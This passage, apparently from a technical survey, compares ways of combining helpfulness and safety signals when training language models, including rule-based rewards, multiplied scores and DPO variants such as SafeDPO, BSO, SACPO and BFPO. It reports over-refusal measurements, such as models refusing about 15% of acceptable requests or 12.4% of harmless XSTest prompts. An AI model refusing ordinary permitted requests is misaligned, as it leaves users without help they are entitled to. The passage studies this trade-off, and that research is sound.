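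Meta also "whitens" the scores, rescaling them to a standard average and spread. Doing this across many prompts wouldn't remove a constant offset specific to one prompt. To check whether the rewards were meaningful on their own, the developers asked three annotators to grade answers on a seven-point scale, and found that the reward scores tracked the grades well overall. Justifying the rule requires this kind of evidence, although overall agreement doesn't rule out errors on particular prompts.

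On tagged prompts, all the answers are scored on the safety scale, so the unknown constant doesn't affect their ranking. But nothing rewards helpfulness, so B beats the refusal only if the safety model happens to give it a higher score.

### Adding rules to a helpful-only reward

OpenAI researchers used a sum in Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They started with a reward model trained on comparisons in which raters considered only helpfulness, and then added a weighted total of scores for particular features:

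total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ measures one feature of the answer. Many are a language model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement is true, such as "the answer refuses", "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer judges the user". The researchers used about 20 features for each kind of request, and their written policy determined which kinds the assistant should refuse.

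They fitted the weights instead of choosing them. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they generated four answers of different quality and ranked them by the policy. For every pair in which answer a should beat answer b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + total(b) − total(a)).

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. Because the loss contains only differences between answers to the same prompt, the constant in r cancels during fitting, as it does during training. Mu and colleagues knew that the base reward differs between prompts, and subtracted the best answer's reward when they plotted their results.

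Fitting the weights also scales the safety penalty to the units of r. Suppose the only feature in the wireless example is whether an answer is unsafe, and the policy ranks both safe answers above A. The penalty has to be 5 for the refusal to score 1 higher than A. If less noisy raters doubled the gaps in r, the same procedure would raise the penalty to 9. However, the procedure can adjust only to the answers in the fitting data, so the penalty may be too small if reinforcement learning later finds an unsafe answer with a much higher r.

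The helpfulness comparisons contained no requests for unsafe content, so r had to extrapolate to them. It gave similar rewards to good refusals, poor refusals and answers containing the forbidden content. Adding the rules separated the three kinds of response and ranked them correctly.

The researchers compared the resulting assistant with one trained on r alone and with one whose reward model had also learned from human comparisons of answers to the safety prompts. Human evaluators checked answers to 353 prompts. Llama Guard 2, an automated safety classifier, checked answers to 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations.

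| Reward | No forbidden content (people) | Did not refuse acceptable requests (people) | Safe on unsafe prompts (Llama Guard 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 85.67% |
| Human safety comparisons included | 100.00% | 84.70% | 98.76% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.27% | 97.01% | 95.19% |

The assistant trained on human comparisons was the safest, but it refused about 15% of acceptable requests. The assistant trained with the rules was somewhat less safe but refused only 3%. When Mu and colleagues dropped the helpfulness score r on the safety prompts and used the rules alone, the assistant refused slightly more often, so r still contributed something there.

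### Multiplying scores on a fixed scale

A year later, OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward for an answer to a safety-related prompt as

h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety. Both run from 0 to 1. Unlike the yes-or-no label used elsewhere, s is 1 for an answer that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The product makes sense because zero has a meaning on both scales. A developer who replaced h with an uncalibrated Bradley–Terry reward would bring back the problem with the constant.

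An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's underlying goals through safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Because this definition partly includes safety, adding the helpfulness and safety scores would count the same fault twice. The overlap does less harm if the scores are multiplied, since a severe violation makes the product zero anyway.

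Suppose the helpfulness score h is 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for the refusal, and the safety score is 0 for A and 1 for the other two. The products are 0, 0.7 and 0.2, which puts B first and A last. If the assistant samples only severe violations, they all score zero, so training favours none of them, whereas with a fixed penalty it would favour the most helpful one.

The penalty for A now depends on how good the safe answers are. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of B over A by about 1,100 but the odds of the refusal over A by only 7.4. If a bare refusal were the only safe answer and the reference model strongly favoured A, the trained model could keep writing A. Giving more credit to refusals that explain themselves and offer alternatives widens the gap between those refusals and A. The product can also favour an answer with a small safety violation. If A's safety score were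 0.8, its product would be 0.72, slightly higher than B's.

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. They trained two versions of a reasoning model with the same architecture and amount of safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other to be as helpful as the safety policy allowed. The second was safer on requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. It was also more helpful when its answers were safe, and its violations were less severe.

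The two versions differed in their example answers as well as their rewards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. Judging the answer instead of the request probably explains part of the gain. OpenAI's earlier o3 model, trained to refuse, fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a blunter request for the same information.

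## Writing the safety labels into the preference pairs

During reinforcement learning, a developer can penalise each unsafe answer as the assistant writes it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains only on recorded pairs, so the safety labels can affect training only through those pairs. The main attraction of this approach is faster training. Kim and colleagues trained an assistant with SafeDPO in 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took nearly ten hours, including training its reward and cost models.

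### How DPO uses the pairs

The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's, so a developer can put the model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss. Write m for the margin, the winner's reward minus the loser's:

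m = β · ln(trained odds of y_w over y_l ÷ reference odds of y_w over y_l).

The DPO loss is the average of −ln σ(m). Training starts from the reference model, where m is 0. If 88 of 100 records list answer A (the working instructions) as the winner over B (the lawful alternatives), the loss is lowest when A's margin over B is 2.

### The odds of the ideal safe model

With a safety penalty, the reward is r − C·s, where C is again the size of the penalty and not the bare refusal. Nguyen and colleagues start from the ideal model for this reward and divide the winner's probability by the loser's, which leaves

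π*(y_w)/π*(y_l) = [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] · e^((r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β) · e^(−C(s_w − s_l)/β).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, e^(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) equals the raters' odds, p/(1 − p). Substituting these odds gives

ideal odds = reference odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) × e^(−C(s_w − s_l)/β).

Suppose C is 5, β is 1 and the reference model writes A and B equally often. The ideal odds of A over B are 1 × 7.4 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.05, so the model writes B about 20 times as often as A. The target margin for A over B is 2 − 5 = −3. This target is the same for every β, but a smaller β makes the implied odds more extreme. At a β of 0.1, the model writes A about once for every 10 trillion times it writes B.

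Only the substitution of p/(1 − p) needs the Bradley–Terry model. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formula for the ideal model holds for any reward. Mistakes in the helpfulness labels also enter through the substitution.

If raters mark unsafe answers down by k, their log-odds for A over B are 2 − k, and the target margin becomes 2 − k − C. If k is 2 and C is 5, the total penalty is 7, and at β = 1 the model writes B 148 times as often as A, instead of 20 times as often if k were 0. A developer who adjusts C by watching how safe the trained model is can compensate for a constant k, since a C of 3 and a k of 2 have the same effect as a C of 5 alone. No single C can compensate if k varies with the kind of unsafe answer, as it does when raters react strongly to violence and hardly at all to wireless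 theft.

The formula also raises any error in the odds to the power 1/β. Raters who answer at random 10% of the time choose A with odds of 5.4 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1. This error makes the ideal odds too low by a factor of 1.4 at β = 1 and about 25 at β = 0.1.

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring answer A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C always equal the log-odds of preferring A to C. If the raters' log-odds don't satisfy this equation, no Bradley–Terry model can match all three.

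### Why the penalty alone is too weak

One way to train towards these odds is to put the penalty inside the DPO loss:

−ln σ(m + C(s_w − s_l)).

If A wins in 88 records and B wins in 12, setting C to 5 means the loss is lowest when A's score is about 3 below B's. The penalty changes how strongly each record pushes the model, but never the direction. At the start of training, each record in which A wins still pushes A's score up, but with a weight of 0.007 instead of 0.5. Each record in which B wins pushes B's score up with a weight of 0.993, so the 12 records together outweigh the 88.

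Pairs commonly have only one record each. A would then win on about 88 of 100 prompts like the wireless question, and nothing on those prompts would push the model towards B.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests how much this matters. When they added the penalty to DPO and left the helpfulness labels unchanged, the share of harmless answers rose from 38.6% with no penalty to 49.5% with a penalty of 5 and 51.6% with a penalty of 10. At the β of 0.1 they used, the ideal model for a penalty of 10 would almost never write an unsafe answer unless it scored nearly 10 units higher than the safe ones or the reference model strongly favoured it.

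### Swapping and dropping pairs

SafeDPO and BSO, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, therefore change the records before training.

| Winner, loser | SafeDPO, first version | SafeDPO as published, and BSO | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | Keep | Keep | No |
| Safe, unsafe | Keep | Keep | Yes |
| Unsafe, safe | Swap | Swap | Yes |
| Unsafe, unsafe | Keep | Drop | No |

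Kim and colleagues released the first version in May 2025 and published the revised one in 2026. Both versions report the same main results, so they don't show the effect of dropping pairs with two unsafe answers.

Nguyen and colleagues justify the swap as a substitute for a very large penalty C. If C were bigger than A's lead in helpfulness, B would be the better answer, and swapping the labels has the same effect without putting a huge number into the loss. They drop pairs in which both answers are unsafe because a safe model should write neither, so it would learn nothing useful from their order.

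Dropping pairs in which both answers are unsafe can remove much of the data. If every recorded answer to a prompt is unsafe, the training data contains nothing about that prompt, and the model has to generalise from others. The amount lost depends on how strict the safety labels are. In the curriculum-learning study described earlier, GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the "safer" answers in a PKU-SafeRLHF sample to be unsafe. If the other answers in those pairs were unsafe too, a developer using GPT-4o-mini's labels would drop about four-fifths of the sample.

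### What the swap discards

After swapping, all 100 comparisons of A and B list B as the winner. The records would be identical whether 55 or all 100 raters had chosen A, so the strength of the original preference is lost, along with the target of −3.

The new records are a case of separation, so no finite margin is best. The penalty C no longer determines the final margin, only how far the margin grows before training slows down. The table repeats the earlier table-of-scores calculation, with a step size of 1 and B winning every time.

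| Updates | B's margin over A, C = 0 | B's margin over A, C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 12.6 |

A developer who never wants an unsafe answer can accept this loss of information, because it doesn't matter to them how helpful A is. The comparisons between B and the refusal are unchanged and still teach the model to prefer the constructive answer. The loss matters more to a developer who would accept a mild violation for a large gain in helpfulness. If a rater wrongly marks a good answer as unsafe, the swap turns a correct helpfulness label into a false one.

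### Gaps in the proofs

Kim and colleagues model strict safety by giving every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity. In the proof in the first version of their paper, they state that this does not change the difference between the rewards of two answers with the same safety label. This is true for two safe answers, but for two unsafe answers the difference is minus infinity minus minus infinity, which is undefined.

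The published proof instead rests on the claim that such pairs "lie outside the support of the preference data distribution" and so contribute nothing to the loss. But the pairs come from the reference model, which does write unsafe answers. The ideal trained model is the one that gives unsafe answers zero probability.

Subtracting a finite penalty C from the rewards of two unsafe answers leaves their difference unchanged, however large C is, which is a reason to keep the pair. As C grows, the ideal model's probability of writing either answer shrinks towards zero, so keeping or dropping the pair leads to the same ideal model. The choice still matters because real training stops before reaching that ideal, and a pair kept in the data can teach the model to write the more helpful of two unsafe answers.

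Kim and colleagues also prove that the size of the penalty in the loss doesn't change the ideal model. In the first version, the proof relies on infinity plus any number still being infinity. The result is correct in the limit, but training never reaches the limit, and the table above shows that the penalty changes the margin at every earlier stage.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that minimising any of their losses recovers the ideal safe model. Their proof uses the raters' real odds for every pair, including the records in which they preferred the unsafe answer. They then train on swapped and dropped pairs, where those odds no longer hold. The theorem therefore explains where the penalty in the loss comes from, but it doesn't apply to the model they train.

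### A family of losses

BSO gives developers a choice of loss. Nguyen and colleagues compare the raters' odds against the winner, (1 − p)/p, with the odds that the model implies:

R = e^(−(m + C(s_w − s_l))).

A large R means that the model ranks the winner much too low. The losses measure the gap between the two odds with a Bregman divergence, which is the distance between a convex curve and its tangent line. Each convex curve gives a different loss, and one of them gives the logistic loss used in SafeDPO. All the losses have the same minimum on data that obey the Bradley–Terry model, but their minima can differ on other data.

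The losses differ in how strongly they weight each record. The values below follow from the weights Nguyen and colleagues derive. In SBA, the version they prefer, the setting λ controls how fast the weight grows with R.

| Loss | R = 1 | Short of the penalty by 5 (R = e⁵) | Past the penalty by 5 (R = e⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Least squares | 4 | about 44,000 | about 300 |
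| SBA, λ = 0.2 | 0.5 | about 100 | 0.68 |

Nguyen and colleagues choose SBA because it emphasises pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser, while treating two equally safe answers much as DPO does. Their analysis covers values of R near 1 and very large values, but not values near zero, where the logistic weight shrinks while the SBA weight starts to rise again. On unchanged data, records in which the other answer wins would stop the margin from growing. Swapping removes those records, so the loss pushes harder as the margin grows.

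Large penalties also produce extreme weights. The best C in their experiments was 30. At the start of training, the published formula with C = 30 gives a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser a weight of about 10¹⁵, compared with 0.5 for two safe answers. Their settings cap the size of each update, but that wouldn't restore the balance between pairs within a batch. Unless the code limits the weights in some other way, comparisons of helpfulness between safe answers would have almost no effect on the update from any batch that contains one of these pairs.

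### How large a penalty worked

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight penalties between 5 and 50 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. With small penalties, the model stayed helpful but became only slightly safer. A penalty of 30 gave the best balance, and results got worse from 40 upwards. They also varied λ from 0 to 1, with the penalty C fixed at 30. The best value was 0.2, and both helpfulness and safety collapsed at 0.6 and above. They attribute the collapse to too much emphasis on pairs with an unsafe loser. The weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly also grows with λ, which may contribute.

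In the main comparison, BSO was the only method to improve both helpfulness and safety on Qwen2.5-0.5B and on Llama-3.2-3B. The gain was smaller on the Llama model. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the penalty study on that model and warn that the best settings can vary between models.

Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with penalties of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The share of harmless answers stayed high at every penalty, including 0, so the swap alone accounted for most of the safety gain. A penalty of 50 made the model less helpful. With a penalty this large, the logistic weight stays close to 1, so training keeps lowering the probability of unsafe answers at nearly full strength long after it has separated them from the safe ones. Earlier research had found that this kind of training can make a model's writing degenerate, so Kim and colleagues recommend a penalty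 between 0 and 10.

Developers can't directly compare penalty values across these experiments. SafeDPO was already safe with no penalty, while BSO improved only slightly at its smallest penalties, even though both methods swap the same pairs. The experiments used different models and losses, and a penalty of 30 has a very different effect on a weight that levels off at 1 than on one that grows exponentially.

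### Costs on harmless requests

Strict training can also make a model refuse requests that only sound dangerous. Kim and colleagues ran their models on XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The table gives the share of 250 harmless requests that each model refused fully or partly, and the share of 200 harmful requests that it answered harmlessly.

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmless answers to harmful requests |
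|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Cherednichenko and Klypa found a similar trade-off across eight families of open models. DPO and SafeDPO produced some of the safest models, but these models refused more harmless requests and wrote lower-quality answers. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers were promoting a competing method and tuned its settings, but used published defaults for the other methods.

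They also found that with DPO and SafeDPO, the probability of the preferred answers fell well below its starting value during training on the Gemma-2 model they examined. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two answers. In the running example, B can become less likely as long as A falls faster, and the lost probability goes to other answers, which could be bare refusals or nonsense. An unlimited margin makes this worse because widening the gap keeps lowering the loss.

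DPO's β doesn't reliably prevent the drift. When Cherednichenko and Klypa varied β on a Llama 3.1 model, larger values didn't predictably keep DPO or SafeDPO closer to the reference model, so the power 1/β in the formula for the ideal odds is a poor guide to how far a real model will move. Their method adds a separate term that keeps each answer's probability near its starting value.

### Scoring with models from the same project

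SafeDPO and BSO both train on Peking University's data, and both papers measure helpfulness and safety mainly with the university's public reward and cost models. This is a fair test of whether a method has learned the patterns in those labels and can apply them to new prompts. It also allows a rough comparison between methods trained on the same data.

It can't show whether those patterns are the right ones. If the raters' choices partly reflect safety, the reward model will learn to score safe answers as more helpful than they are. This may partly explain why the public reward model disagreed with the human raters whom Kim and colleagues told to ignore safety.

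Even two reward models from this project can rank the same methods differently. SafeDPO scored higher than Safe RLHF for helpfulness on the newer model but far lower on the older one, which closely resembles the reward model that Safe RLHF used in training.

Nguyen and colleagues added an outside judge, DeepSeek-V4, which also rated BSO the most helpful and the safest on the Llama model. This is useful independent evidence on safety but weaker evidence on helpfulness, because they reused the instructions from Kim and colleagues under which GPT-4 had favoured safe answers.

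A better check compares only pairs in which both answers are safe. When Kim and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1 as the judge, it found SafeDPO more helpful than Safe RLHF in 59.7% of pairs and more helpful than DPO trained on helpfulness labels in 62.1%. SafeDPO's advantage in these pairs therefore doesn't come just from the judge rewarding safety. The comparison leaves out prompts on which the other model complied with a dangerous request, so it doesn't measure overall helpfulness.

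### Training in two steps

Wachi and colleagues leave the pairs as they are. Their method, SACPO, trains first for helpfulness and then for safety, using the helpful model as the new reference model. If g is a score that rises with safety and λ is the weight on it, the second step uses a strength of β/λ instead of β. The two steps multiply:

π_ref · e^(r/β) · e^(λg/β) = π_ref · e^((r + λg)/β).

The result is the ideal model for the combined reward, so in theory the order of the steps doesn't matter. In the running example at β = 1, the first step gives A a probability of 86.7%. A second step that penalises A by 5 lowers A's probability to 4.2% and raises B's to 84.4%. Subtracting the penalty in a single step gives the same probabilities.

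The helpfulness and safety data can come from different prompts. Neither dataset has to consist of pairs, because a developer can replace DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains on single answers marked desirable or undesirable. The helpfulness preferences keep their full strength, including those for unsafe answers, and any safety leak in them remains.

If the second step uses harmlessness comparisons as its safety labels, it also learns which of two safe answers is safer. With the costs used earlier (2 for A, −2 for B and −3 for the refusal) and λ at 1, B falls to 66.5% and the refusal rises to 24.5%. Yes-or-no labels avoid this shift, at least in the ideal case, because they treat B and the refusal as equally safe.

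Kim and colleagues found in their tests that 89.6% of SACPO's answers were harmless, compared with 96.9% of SafeDPO's, and that SACPO also scored lower on helpfulness. But they downloaded the SACPO model instead of training it from the same starting point as the others, so the methods may not explain all of the difference in scores.

### A finite target for each kind of pair

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, avoid unlimited margins by giving each kind of pair a fixed target. Their method, BFPO, uses a squared loss, so overshooting the target costs as much as falling short. The target for the more helpful answer's margin is

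1.5 × (1 if the winner is safe) − 0.5 × (1 if the loser is safe) − α,

where α is a constant that the developer chooses.

| Winner, loser | Target, α = 0 | Target, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, unsafe | 1.5 | 1 |
| Safe, safe | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe, safe | −0.5 | −1 |

Zhang and colleagues rank a helpful unsafe answer below an unhelpful unsafe one, because the helpful answer's detail makes it more dangerous. The target for a pair of unsafe answers should therefore be negative, which requires a positive α. But the paper recommends negative values of α, which in this formula would favour the more helpful unsafe answer.

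A squared loss averages the targets of conflicting records. With α at 0, if 88 of 100 raters choose A, the target margin for A over B is 0.88 × (−0.5) + 0.12 × (−1.5) = −0.62. If they split evenly, it is −1. The target therefore keeps some of the helpfulness preference, but it varies linearly with the share of raters who chose A, not with their log-odds. With α at 0.5, the target is −1 whatever the raters chose, so their preference is lost completely, as it is after a swap.

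BFPO doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula. Its theory measures an answer's helpfulness by its Borda count against the model's other answers, so the score can change when those other answers change.

| Method | Helpfulness labels | Safety labels | Must both cover the same pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO and BSO | Pairs | Yes or no for each answer | Yes |
| SACPO | Pairs or single answers | Pairs or single answers | No |
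| BFPO | Pairs | Yes or no for each answer, from the dataset or a classifier | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral, an open model, on a mixture of helpfulness and safety data. Its answers scored 39.7 for harmlessness with DPO and 95.2 with BFPO, while a standard helpfulness score fell slightly, from 14.7 to 13.3. Much of the safety gain may come from the bounded target rather than the safety labels, because identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss with the same target for every pair, scored 89.8. However, Cherednichenko and Klypa found that IPO made their models only slightly safer, so a bounded target doesn't guarantee safety on other models and data.
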